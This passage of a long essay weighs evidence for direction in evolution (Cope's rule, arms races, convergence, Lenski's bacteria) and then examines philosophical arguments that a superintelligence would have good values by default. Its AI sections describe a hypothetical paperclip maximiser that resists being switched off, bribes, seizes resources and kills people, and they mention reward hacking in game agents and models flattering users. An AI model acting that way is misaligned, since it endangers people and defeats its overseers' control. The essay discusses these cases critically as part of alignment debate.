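More recent arguments mostly concern the other categories. In *Punctuated equilibria from 2008 to 2023*, Lieberman and Strotz (2025) attribute most challenges to punctuated equilibrium to changing definitions of stasis rather than new data. Their reading would make stasis more common, so it doesn't support claims of widespread trends. Ergon (2026) raises a more serious difficulty in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*. With realistic measurement errors, Hunt's method often can't estimate how much the steps vary, so it may overstate or understate the strength of directional evolution.

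A weak bias can also go undetected in a short series. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a paper of August 2026 on human evolution, points out that a small, persistent bias looks like noise at a fine scale and like a trend at a coarse one. Suppose a trait changes in random steps that average 0.1 upwards, with a standard deviation of 1. After 25 steps the bias has moved the trait by 2.5, while chance typically moves it by about 5 in either direction. After 10,000 steps the bias has moved it by 1,000 and chance by only about 100. Hunt's surveys are therefore good evidence against strong, steady trends within species, but they don't rule out faint ones that add up over much longer periods.

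### Animals that did get bigger

The best evidence for such a trend concerns body size. Cope thought that mammals had an innate tendency to become larger. Biologists dropped that idea but still call the trend toward larger bodies "Cope's rule".

*Cope's Rule and the Dynamics of Body Mass Evolution* (Alroy, 1998) tested the rule on 1,534 species of North American fossil mammals. Alroy estimated their weights mainly from the size of a lower molar. He then paired newer species with older ones of the same genus as their probable ancestors, which gave him 779 pairs. The newer species was larger in 442 of them, or 57 per cent. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a result that lopsided would turn up less than once in a thousand tries. On average, the newer species was 9.1 per cent heavier.

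The two species in a pair first appeared 2.6 million years apart on average. An increase this small, repeated at that interval for 65 million years, makes an animal almost nine times as heavy. Alroy calculated that this was enough to account for the gradual rise in the average weight of mammals. Some of his pairs must have been wrong, but wrong pairs would tend to hide a real trend rather than create one.

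This trend is driven by McShea's most direct test, but it is far from uniform. More than four pairs in ten showed a decrease or no change, and the bias was close to zero among small mammals. The trend also does not explain the largest jump in the record. The average mammal in Alroy's data weighed 150 grams in the last million years before the dinosaurs died out, and about a kilogram in the first million years afterwards, probably because the extinction of large dinosaurs left room for large mammals.

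Body size increased much more in the sea, but in a different way. Heim and colleagues (2015), in *Cope's rule in the evolution of marine animals*, compiled body sizes for 17,208 genera from the past 542 million years. The average volume rose 150-fold and the maximum more than 100,000-fold, while the minimum fell by less than a factor of ten. A random walk starting from small sizes could not reproduce this pattern, so a stable minimum doesn't prove that a trend is passive.

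Most of the increase in marine animals' average size came from some classes producing more genera than others. For example, ten genera of size 1 and ten of size 100 have an average size of 50.5. If the large genera multiply to thirty and the small ones stay at ten, the average rises to about 75, even though no lineage has grown. Heim and colleagues therefore found a real direction in the history of marine animals, but they did not find that larger individuals in a population generally have an advantage.

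Gould had dismissed Cope's rule as largely an artefact, and these two studies are good evidence that he was wrong about mammals and marine animals. But the marine result fits his argument in *Tempo and Mode in the Macroevolutionary Reconstruction of Darwinism* (Gould 1995) that if species are mostly stable, trends must come from some species lasting longer or branching more often than others.

The pattern varies among other groups. Corals seem to have become larger, but insects do not, according to Stanford News (2015). *Turtle body size evolution is determined by lineage-specific specializations* (2023) found no directional trend in turtles and describes such trends as rare among vertebrates, except in mammals and pterosaurs. Researchers dispute whether dinosaurs followed Cope's rule, and *Ecological determinants of Cope's rule and its inverse* (2024) lists them among the groups in which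 it has been reported. Large animals can fight off rivals, catch bigger prey and survive longer without food, but they also need more food and breed more slowly, so larger size is probably not always an advantage.

### Arms races

Selection can favour the same change for a very long time if each improvement in one species makes a further improvement useful in another. The rough-skinned newt of western North America carries the same poison as a pufferfish, and in some places a single newt has enough to kill several people. Garter snakes eat these newts, and where the newts are very poisonous, the snakes are usually very resistant. On Vancouver Island, the newts have little or no poison and the snakes have little resistance. The newts' poison and the snakes' resistance have probably each increased in response to the other.

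The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij argued that something similar happened across the sea floor. Over the past 200 million years or so, crabs, fish and drilling snails became better at breaking into shells. Many of their prey evolved thicker shells, narrower openings and spines, or began to burrow. Fossil shells preserve drill holes and healed cracks, so Vermeij had direct evidence of the attacks as well as the armour.

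In a 1997 review of Gould's book *Full House*, the biologist Richard Dawkins used arms races to defend a limited kind of progress. Gould had focused on complexity, and Dawkins replied that animals can become steadily better equipped for their way of life whether or not they become more complex. This seems right, and it supports Darwin's idea that later species are "higher" in the sense of being better competitors.

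An arms race can improve an animal's weapons and defences without improving its prospects. A gazelle that runs faster than its ancestors is no safer if cheetahs have become faster too. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that within many groups, old genera and families were about as likely to die out as young ones. Later studies have found exceptions, but lineages do not become safe from extinction by accumulating adaptations. Arms races can also stop. Some garter snakes are now so resistant to newt toxin that no newt in their area can poison them, but highly resistant snakes tend to crawl more slowly.

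### Would it happen again?

A different argument for direction comes from convergent evolution, in which unrelated lineages independently evolve the same solution. If this happens often, evolution may be more predictable than the changes of direction in any one lineage suggest. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a lens that focuses an image on a retina. Flowering plants have evolved one efficient form of photosynthesis more than sixty times. Nautilus reports that the biologist David Wake's favourite example is a salamander adaptation that seemed unique but also evolved independently in three other salamander species.

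The British palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris made the most ambitious argument from such examples. In *Life's Solution* (2003) he argued that there are only so many workable ways to see, swim or think, and that evolution finds them again and again. He concluded that a creature with something like human intelligence was close to inevitable. His argument doesn't require an internal drive, because he thought evolution was directed by the limited number of good solutions available.

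Conway Morris was answering Gould, who had drawn the opposite lesson from some of the same fossils. Gould's *Wonderful Life* (1989) described the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit of strange animal fossils about 508 million years old. Gould thought a naturalist living then could not have predicted which of the animals would leave descendants, so he expected a replay of "the tape of life" to turn out differently. To illustrate how small a change might be enough, a critic in The New York Review of Books imagined a replay with a single animal moved two feet to its left.

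Both men's arguments had weaknesses. Researchers later found that several of Gould's strangest animals were relatives of familiar groups, so chance played a smaller part in the Burgess Shale than he had thought. Conway Morris could list hundreds of convergences, but nobody can list the cases where a solution might have evolved and did not. New Zealand had no large land mammals for tens of millions of years, and although moas came to browse like deer, nothing there came to resemble a monkey. Human-level intelligence has evolved only once, as far as anyone knows, and that case is weak evidence that it was likely, because any species able to ask the question is itself an example.

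Convergence among close relatives, such as Wake's four salamanders, may also partly reflect the kind of bias in variation that Whitman had in mind.

A small version of the experiment Gould thought no one could ever run was already under way. In 1988 the American biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor and fed them all the same small amount of glucose each day. They have passed 75,000 generations, and his team has frozen samples every 500 generations so that it can restart the experiment from any of them.

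Much of the evolution was repeatable. All twelve populations came to grow faster and have larger cells. By 50,000 generations, the average population grew about 70 per cent faster than the ancestor in direct competition, and it was still improving slowly. All twelve also lost the ability to feed on ribose, a sugar absent from their flasks. Selection and mutation bias both favoured this loss, because it gave a slight advantage and the mutation responsible was unusually common.

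The flasks also contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, cells in one flask began to eat it, and the population grew several times denser. None of the other eleven populations has evolved this ability. Zachary Blount, working with Lenski, restarted the population from frozen samples of different ages. Citrate use evolved again in a few of the restarts, but only in those from generation 20,000 or later. Earlier mutations had apparently made citrate use possible, though that later benefit was not why they had spread.

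The experiment partly supports both Conway Morris and Gould. Improvement at the task in hand was entirely predictable when populations had the same ancestor and the same constant surroundings, but the most dramatic change depended on one population's particular history. The implications for animals are less clear. The bacteria faced no predators or changes in climate and did not exchange genes, so their evolution was probably more repeatable in some ways than evolution in nature.

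### How far a direction extends

A direction at one scale may disappear at another. The review *Evolutionary Trends* describes how a group can drift upward passively even though each of its branches is driven, if some branches are driven up and others down. Extinction can also counteract a trend that selection produces within species. Blaire Van Valkenburgh and colleagues found that in several lines of North American fossil dogs, species grew larger and came to eat mostly meat, and that these large specialists died out sooner than other dogs.

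Mass extinctions interrupt trends on a larger scale. By one estimate that Gould cites, up to 96 per cent of marine invertebrate species died out at the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago. He argued that traits which help in ordinary times may not help in such a catastrophe. For example, better jaws and thicker shells that had evolved over a hundred million years would give little protection if the sea lost its oxygen.

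Evolution is therefore most clearly directional where the surroundings or a rival species keep favoring the same change, as in Lenski's flasks or Vermeij's shells. Mammals have also increased in body size over the past 65 million years, and marine animals over more than 500 million, but these larger-scale trends have different causes and many groups do not share them. The maximum size and complexity of life as a whole have risen, but this would be expected even without a drive, because life began near the minimum of both. Nobody has shown that lineages in general are more likely to become complex or intelligent than to become simpler.

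## The claim that a superintelligence would discover moral truth and act on it

No superintelligence exists yet, so nobody can check whether more intelligent ones have better values, in the way that Alroy checked whether newer mammals were heavier. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to be good without help has to argue for it. The most ambitious argument comes from moral philosophy and has three premises:

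1. Some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks.
2. A superintelligence would know these truths.
3. Anyone who knows that an act is right has a motive to do it.

If all three claims are correct, a superintelligence would have a motive to act rightly, whoever built it and for whatever purpose. Suppose it is true that killing people to make paperclips is wrong. A machine that can solve problems far beyond any human's ability should be able to discover this, and the discovery would give it a motive not to kill them.

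A stronger motive can outweigh a moral one, so the argument must also assume that the moral motive would be the strongest. With that assumption, the argument implies that a superintelligence with bad goals is impossible and that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is false.

Some defenders claim only that good values are likely. A forum post, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, argues that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, that these include true moral beliefs, and that believing an act to be wrong strongly motivates them not to do it. One commenter objected that each of these tendencies might be weak. If each of the three steps has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is about 51 per cent (0.8³). At 60 per cent each, it is about 22 per cent.

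### A machine that can question its goals

People sometimes ask whether their goals are worth having, and a superintelligence should be able to ask this too. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use this point against the usual case for fearing superintelligence, which assumes that a superintelligence would escape human control and that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. They think "intelligence" means something different in each assumption. A machine would need general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it, to escape control. But the claim about goals is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal that someone else supplied.

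Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. People who fear such a machine expect it to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. But they don't expect it to conclude that an honest win is more honourable than a bribed one, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon consider this limit on its reasoning arbitrary. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and lose on purpose. They argue that a machine that can think beyond the game about banks and power stations should also be able to ask whether winning matters.

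This is a good objection to anyone who imagines a superintelligence too narrow-minded to notice that its goal is silly. But the machine might notice and pursue the goal anyway. Müller and Cannon reply that "moral insight without moral motivation" would be an extra assumption, which those who fear AI would have to defend. That is fair, but anyone who expects the machine to act on its moral insight is assuming that the motivation comes with it, and has to defend that too. Müller and Cannon still think that a very capable machine with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage, so they don't conclude that AI is safe.

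The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a paperclip maximiser that considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard to compare the two goals, and because it has not yet changed its goal, its standard is still the number of paperclips. By that standard, it should nearly always keep its current goal.

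Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might offer the maximiser 10¹⁷ paperclips for adopting the new goal and threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximiser refuses. The maximiser would then change its goal, but only because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

He also thinks Müller and Cannon confuse two senses in which a thought can be "accessible" to a machine, since a machine can consider a claim without accepting it. A superintelligence could consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but greater intelligence would make it less likely to accept that claim. It could also consider the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. If "better" means "leading to more wins at Go", this claim is false when the number of wins is the same either way, and a good reasoner would reject it.

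The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't see, by some deeper standard, that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that paperclips would then never have been its final goal. He has since admitted that this answer is slightly circular. It assumes that an agent can have a final goal that stays fixed whatever it learns, which believers in motivating moral truths deny.

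### Learning what to want

The American philosopher Steve Petersen makes a different argument, which does not depend on moral truths that exist independently of anyone's goals. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) begins with the difficulty of specifying a goal exactly. If a machine is to make as many paperclips as possible, do staples count? Does a clip count if it is 20 nanometres long, or so flimsy that it would snap at once, or if it can never hold any paper because the machine has turned all the paper into paperclips? Nobody could write down every answer in advance, so a machine with even a slightly abstract goal would have to work out for itself what the goal is.

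This creates a puzzle, which Petersen traces to the philosopher David Hume. To learn that one final goal is better than another, a machine needs a standard, and that standard would seem to be its real final goal. Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence, or how well the machine's beliefs and goals fit together. Scrooge, for example, comes to value company over money, and most readers think he has learned something and not merely changed.

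Coherence requires a planner to cooperate with its own future self. Petersen borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, who imagined a woman called Hortense with the indifference to future Tuesdays that Parfit described. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when Tuesday comes and try to cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen thinks a coherent agent would avoid this conflict with itself.

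Software can copy itself and exchange memories with its copies, so a machine may find no sharp line between its future self and a descendant. It may also find none between its past self and its designers. If so, working out its own goal includes working out what they wanted. The designers got their goals partly from other people, and the machine would find no sharp line there either. Petersen thinks the machine would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which he regards as much the same as ethics.

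The backward step is the weakest. A planner needs its future self to carry out the plan, but it does not need its makers in the same way. A woman whose parents raised her to run the family farm can understand what they wanted and still choose to become a dentist. Petersen could reply that she has goals of her own, while his machine is still looking for some. That reply is reasonable when the machine is trying to work out what an unclear instruction meant, but it supports loyalty to the person who gave the instruction much better than it supports concern for everybody.

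Coherent goals can also be terrible. Petersen mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. Even a machine that did try to reconcile everyone's goals would have to decide whose goals to count and how much weight to give them. It could, for example, reconcile the wishes of all farmers while ignoring those of all pigs.

Petersen claims less than his title suggests. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, partly because his argument depends on several plausible claims all being true. He also accepts that the argument might not apply to a machine with a simple goal. If engineers specified the alloy, shape and size of a paperclip precisely enough, the machine would have nothing left to learn about its goal, and "we would still be in serious trouble".

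### The philosophical views it needs

Häggström says the argument from moral truth requires three views. The first is moral realism. The second, which he calls moral cognitivism, is that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral truth. (Philosophers usually use that term for the view that moral statements express beliefs, which can be true or false.) The third is a form of internalism strong enough to imply that the agent will act on what it has learned. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and remarks on how benign a universe would be if its laws allowed intelligence to exist and also guaranteed that sufficiently intelligent agents would work for the good.

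Moral realism and internalism each have serious defenders, but fewer philosophers hold both. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers for the views of specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. About 65 per cent of these specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26 per cent towards anti-realism. They were more divided on internalism, with 41 per cent for it and 45 per cent against.

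We can't tell from these totals how many people hold both views. If the two opinions were unrelated, the share would be 0.65 × 0.41, or about 27 per cent. If the same people answered both questions, the share can't be more than 41 per cent, and it could be as low as 65.35 + 41.18 − 100, or about 7 per cent. It is probably below 27 per cent, since realists are more likely to reject internalism, and it includes people who accept only conditional internalism, which is too weak for this argument. The argument therefore relies on a combination of views that most specialists reject or doubt, although a survey can't settle which views are true.

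The survey did not ask whether people can know moral truths. Dung says few philosophers now defend moral scepticism, but it is a further claim that intelligence would lead any mind to those truths. A moral mistake need not produce a visible failure, as an engineering mistake eventually does when a bridge falls down. A reasoner can remove contradictions from its moral beliefs, but many different sets of beliefs, including Caligula's, are consistent.

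Realists often answer by comparing ethics with mathematics. Good mathematicians all accept that there are infinitely many primes, though nobody learned this by experiment. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks knowledge always needs experiments. But mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, and a computer can check one line by line. Moral philosophers have no comparable test, and very able ones have disagreed for centuries about whether it is permissible to kill one person to save five.

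A superintelligence would also need a starting point for its moral reasoning. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection shaped human moral beliefs because they helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, whether or not they were true. For example, this may be why people love their own children more than strangers' children. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that these arguments raise basic difficulties for attempts to give AI good values. The arguments are also a problem for anyone who expects an AI to find good values by itself. An AI that starts from what humans have written about morality may inherit our errors, and it is hard to see how it could start from nothing.

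### Knowing without caring

Even if a superintelligence overcame these problems and could answer moral questions better than any philosopher, it might not care about the answers. Dung makes this point in reply to Müller and Cannon, and to Railton's suggestion that moral sensitivity comes with general intelligence. Under the orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent machine could understand morality without having moral final goals. A machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips could write excellent papers on ethics and have no reason to act on their conclusions.

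In a general-audience summary of his article, Dung compares the machine to a footballer who wants her team to win. If she stopped caring about her team, she might join its opponents, so given what she wants now, the change would be a bad idea. The machine could reconsider its goal, but doing so would usually not help it achieve that goal.

Humans seem to revise their final goals, so Dung has to explain why a machine would be different. He suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we never revise. This is not very convincing, because hunger strikers still feel hungry but put a cause above eating, and a believer in benevolent machines only needs a machine to do something similar. Dung's stronger suggestion is that training may give a machine its final goals through a process unrelated to its reasoning, and that humans may not get their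 goals that way.

Dung argues that even strong internalism, which seems the obvious way to connect knowing what is right with caring about it, can't do this. He considers amoralists, people who understand morality very well and are entirely unmoved by it. An amoralist might be an ethics professor who gives her students excellent advice. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that she sincerely judges anything to be wrong. In their view, she is repeating what other people call wrong, or she has not fully grasped what the word means.

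Strong internalism is therefore a rule about what to call a moral judgement, and it doesn't limit what a person or a machine can do. If a music society decides that nobody is a true musician unless music moves them, a pianist who plays perfectly but feels nothing will lose the title, but the recital will sound the same. Similarly, if a machine announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, strong internalism implies only that the announcement was not a sincere moral judgement, which Dung says is "not comforting."

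His reply also shows that "know" is ambiguous. If knowing the moral truth means being able to give the right answers, a superintelligence might well know it, but that wouldn't imply that it had any motive to act on it. If knowing includes caring, whoever knows the moral truth has a motive to act on it. But then nobody can assume that a superintelligence would know it, because that would assume it already has good motives.

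### What a convinced realist can still answer

Some realists make a bolder claim than the one Dung attacks, which is that reason itself can produce a motive. Someone who follows a proof accepts its conclusion without first wanting to. In the same way, they argue, someone who fully understands agony will see that it is worth preventing and will want to prevent it. On this view, Parfit's man is mistaken about Tuesdays, a machine indifferent to agony is making a similar mistake, and a superintelligence ought to make fewer mistakes than we do.

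Moral realists can say that being able to imagine a brilliant machine that wants only paperclips proves little. They can point out that a machine that is brilliant at everything except biology and rejects evolution is also easy to imagine, and nobody expects to meet one. This is a good reply to anyone who treats an imagined machine as evidence of what real machines will probably be like. It is less effective against the orthogonality thesis, which is only about what is possible.

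Realists can also point out that Dung and Häggström assume an agent changes its goals only to serve the goals it already has. This is roughly Hume's view of motivation, which Kant rejected and philosophers still debate. Dung and Häggström therefore have not refuted someone who sides with Kant, but they have shown that the argument from moral truth depends on a disputed theory of motivation as well as on the existence of moral truths.

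Even if the realists are right, a perfectly moral superintelligence might not be safe for people, and safety is what most of those who expect benevolence by default are hoping for. Häggström considers what would follow if the true morality required us to produce as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that acted on it would have strong reason to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very unlikely to be the best arrangement for this, so it would replace us. Häggström quotes Bostrom's compromise of setting aside the Milky Way for humanity and devoting almost all the rest of the universe to pleasure. Müller and Cannon also accept that human extinction could be the best outcome, and Dung thinks that in that case we probably ought not to resist.

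### The evidence from human beings

Some believers in the argument appeal to human history, the only long record of the morals of intelligent agents. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. Dung discusses this example and names Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception. But many German scientists left Germany because the government had dismissed them for being Jewish, so their departure is poor evidence that physics improves moral judgement. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, were enthusiastic Nazis.

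The American philosopher Michael Huemer argued in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) that human values have become steadily more liberal, and that the best explanation is that liberalism is objectively correct and people are gradually recognising it. Slavery was once legal in most of the world and is now illegal almost everywhere. Far more countries let women vote than in 1900, and far fewer torture criminals in public. Genes change too slowly to explain this shift, and saying that culture changed doesn't explain why so many cultures changed in the same direction.

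Calling this shift progress would require a standard for what counts as better, as *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021), on the Blog of the APA, points out. Ayala made the same point about evolution. Huemer's argument avoids one possible form of circular reasoning, because he can begin with a trend towards liberal values without assuming that they are better. He then has to show that moral truth explains the trend better than anything else.

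In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Hopster (2019) accepts that there seems to have been a global shift but argues that anti-realism explains it better. An anti-realist could point out that people who trade with strangers have reasons to respect their rights, and that mercy requires less sacrifice from rich people. Oppressed groups also want better treatment whether or not moral truths exist, and they can sometimes force others to provide it.

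Powerful countries have also spread their values. In 1873 the Sultan of Zanzibar closed his slave market under threat of a British naval blockade. It would be odd to count this as an independent discovery that slavery was wrong. The number of independent cases matters a great deal. If ten societies each moved at random in one of two directions, the chance of all ten moving the same way would be 2 × (½)¹⁰, or about one in 500. If nine of them copied the tenth, their agreement would need no further explanation. Osborn's argument from titanothere horns had the same weakness, because it also counted cases that were not independent.

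The record is also more mixed than a list of reforms suggests. Germany had some of the best universities in the world when it turned to Nazism. People now raise and kill far more animals than in 1800, often in worse conditions, although they know much more about how animals feel pain.

Huemer may still be right that some of the change came from moral insight. Many people came to see that slavery was wrong after reading accounts by former slaves. But those readers could already feel sympathy, and the accounts gave them facts that engaged it. We therefore can't infer from moral progress in humans how knowledge would affect a machine that had no sympathy to begin with.

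### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known people warning that superintelligence could kill everyone, once believed that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right. He described this belief in 2008 in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. As a teenager in 1997, he wanted somebody to build a superintelligence as fast as possible, and he thought he had a nearly formal proof that this was right.

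His proof began with the possibility that life has no meaning. In that case, he reasoned, every outcome has a value of zero. Let *p* be the probability that life does have meaning, and let *V* be the value that building a superintelligence would then have. The expected value of building one is

p × V + (1 − p) × 0 = p × V

The same is true of every other choice, so he reasoned that he could ignore the possibility that life is meaningless, because it never affects a decision. If life does have meaning, humans had failed for thousands of years to discover it, so in his view they needed a superintelligence to tell them what it was. Anyone who feared that the machine would wipe out humanity had to believe either that this was the right thing to do, or that nothing was right and so building the machine was not wrong.

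Yudkowsky later saw that he had treated "should" as a kind of force that would bind any mind that understood it. He had assumed, without noticing, that an argument able to compel every possible mind would be what people mean by "right". By his own account, he was good at refuting other people's positions but never examined his own as severely. When someone objected that no "ought" can follow from pure logic, he replied that a similar argument would prove nothing exists.

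He began to change his mind in 2000, when, as he describes in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them "even if life is meaningless". If no moral truth can compel a machine, people still care whether they live, so the value of that case is not zero for them and it no longer cancels out of the calculation. One of the people he had in mind was Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute.

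At first Yudkowsky thought this was a small gap he could repair. He began working out how to put a morality into a machine as a fallback, in case superintelligences did not produce motives from pure logic. That forced him to think about what the machine's program would have to contain, which his earlier philosophy had let him avoid. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* describes how slowly he abandoned his earlier view. In 2001 he still regarded the fallback as a precaution against something unlikely, and he still planned to build the machine quickly.

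He gave up the belief in late 2002. In another essay on Read the Sequences, a site that collects his writing, he says that the decisive idea came from a science fiction story he was trying to write, about a process that steered the world towards particular outcomes without being a mind. Imagining this let him separate the power to reach a goal from everything else he associated with intelligence, including a sense of right and wrong. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he writes that he then looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw what they would really have done.

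Yudkowsky wrote these essays years after the events and warned that he did not fully trust his memory. They also describe only one man's change of mind, which does not prove that his earlier belief was false. Still, he had no obvious motive to invent the change, since it meant admitting that his original plan had been disastrous. His story is most useful for showing where his confidence came from. He never had an account of how a machine would get from knowing what is right to wanting it, and he gave up the belief after trying to design such a machine.

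## The claim that good values come with learning, cooperation or technological evolution

Yudkowsky had assumed that a machine that knew what was right would want to do it. Other people expect machines to have good values, but for reasons that don't depend on moral truths. Some think a machine picks up good values as it learns about the world. Others think that any society of intelligent agents will need moral rules, or that technology as a whole develops in a good direction.

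### Learning as children do

Railton (2020) starts *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* with infants, who can tell by nine months what other people are trying to do. In their second year they will try to help a stranger who is failing at a task, even if nobody offers them a reward. At three or four they object to an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair. Adults teach them little of this explicitly.

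Railton thinks infants learn morality with the same general abilities that they use to learn about objects. To predict what people will do, an infant has to work out what they believe and want, which may differ from what she believes and wants herself. Moral judgement requires much the same skill. She must also trust people before she has evidence that they deserve it, because an infant who relied on nobody would never find out who was reliable. Conversation depends on similar trust, since listening to people is worthwhile only if most of them are trying to be informative.

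This is why Railton suspects that moral sensitivity and general intelligence develop together. He finds some support in keypad polls of his students, taken during lectures at the University of Michigan. He asked them to imagine a runaway trolley about to kill five workers. In one version, you can save them by beckoning to a large man across the track, who will step in front of the trolley and stop it with his body. Between 60 and 70 per cent of students said you should not beckon. In another version, you wave the five workers off the track, but a man standing beside it also sees you, steps the same way and dies. Between 70 and 90 per cent said you should wave.

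In both versions, your gesture saves five people and lures one to his death. Most of the students polled said they would trust a roommate less for beckoning, but waving usually made no difference. Railton infers that they were picturing the kind of person who would make each gesture. He calls the polls "suggestive only", but his explanation is plausible, and it fits his view that moral judgement relies on a general ability to understand people.

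A swindler relies on that ability too. He has to know what his victim believes, fears and hopes for, and he may know it better than the victim's friends do. This illustrates Dung's reply to Railton that someone can understand morality without being motivated to act morally.

Railton could answer that toddlers want to help the stranger as well as understand the problem, but evolution gave toddlers an inborn disposition to cooperate. Railton describes curiosity and default trust as "priors", or starting assumptions, and asks what machines would learn if they were "equipped with such priors". Somebody would have to equip them, so his chapter is better as a proposal for building good machines than as a reason to expect that machines will be good by default.

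Railton also mentions psychopaths, who tend to have trouble with attention, self-control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. This might suggest that a machine could not be a brilliant planner without moral feeling, but two abilities can fail together because they depend on the same part of the brain. A stroke often affects both speech and the right hand, even though talking doesn't require a right hand. Railton accepts that manipulative people can be intelligent and do well for a long time by exploiting others.

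### Values absorbed from human writing

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn differently, first by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that they absorb human values this way along with human knowledge. He gives the example of a model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is". Most writers would continue with something like "morally wrong", so the model will too.

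Heylighen contrasts this with how living things acquired their values. An animal dies if it stops feeding and repairing itself, so natural selection gave animals internal signals that steer them away from danger. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before it can kill the animal. Competition for food and mates also made many animals selfish and eager to dominate. A language model has no body to maintain, and people choose models for their usefulness. Heylighen therefore expects models to be submissive, and he worries more about them flattering deluded users than seizing power.

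This argument is better than expecting goodness from intelligence alone, because it includes a source for the values. But human writing contains far more than its authors' moral opinions. Crime novels are full of plans for murder and theft, and historians describe real ones, though Heylighen says human writing is highly unlikely to include them. A model that predicts text well has to continue a murderer's confession as convincingly as a sermon. It learns from this writing how people with many different values talk and act, which doesn't determine whose values will guide it.

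Even the sincere moral opinions in the writing may be wrong. A language model trained on everything that Europeans published before 1700 would probably treat slavery as much more acceptable than most people do now.

### The frame problem

Heylighen also argues that a machine could not be intelligent without such values. He relies on the frame problem, which is the difficulty of deciding what to consider when there is far too much to consider everything. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn. Over 60 turns, the number of possible sequences is

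30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Ordinary language is worse. If a model writes an answer of 500 words and chooses each from a vocabulary of 10,000, it could write 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ different answers. No computer will ever compare them all.

An intelligent agent therefore has to ignore nearly every possibility, so it needs a sense of what is relevant. Heylighen says values supply this sense. A hungry animal notices fruit and predators and pays little attention to pebbles. Language models get their sense of relevance from human writing, which mixes facts and values, so he concludes that nobody could remove the values and keep the intelligence. For this reason, he thinks the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

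Heylighen applies the idea to the paperclip story. He argues that a language model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production will suggest plausible steps, such as better machinery and cheaper materials. He puts the probability that it will suggest using human flesh at zero, because nothing in its training makes that a sensible continuation.

The frame problem shows that an agent needs some way of telling what matters, but what matters depends on what the agent is trying to do. AlphaGo considers only a tiny fraction of the possible moves in Go, and it learned which ones to consider from human games and from winning and losing, without having any moral values. A burglar can be excellent at judging what matters for a burglary, noticing the unlocked window and the absence of a dog and ignoring the roses.

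Heylighen might reply that Go is a small, closed world, whereas an agent in the real world needs the great variety of human values. That is probably true of an agent that has to understand people. But a burglar also has to understand people to guess when a family will be out, and he can use their wishes to predict what they will do without sharing any of them.

Heylighen uses the same reasoning against instrumental convergence. He argues that an AI that tried to eliminate every obstacle to making paperclips would have to list hurricanes, rust, termites, nesting birds and endless others. If it replaced wood with metal to stop termites, it would have more rust. He is right that no agent could finish the list, but it wouldn't need to. A mining company, for example, can clear a village out of its way without first working out what to do about every bird.

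### What further training can change

Language models are first trained to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high score, or reward. The reward may come from people's opinions of its answers, or from a test such as whether a program runs.

Heylighen regards training on people's opinions as a way of strengthening the values a model has already absorbed. If a developer forced a model to maximise a single number, he expects that it would exploit loopholes in the measurement, and become less flexible and creative because it would neglect everything else. This may be a good reason not to build such a model. But he accepts that exploitation becomes more likely as the pressure to maximise one value increases, so good values absorbed at the start might not survive later training.

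Dung argues that in ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward determines the system's final goal. Some programs trained on video games have learned to collect points forever by moving in circles instead of playing the game as its designers intended. He thinks a system can become good at pursuing almost any reward. However, he leaves open whether just any reward could be used to train a system to do a wide range of difficult real-world tasks, and whether his conclusion holds for systems trained in other ways. A language model trained first on human writing and then by reinforcement learning combines two kinds of training, so neither his argument nor Heylighen's settles what it will value.

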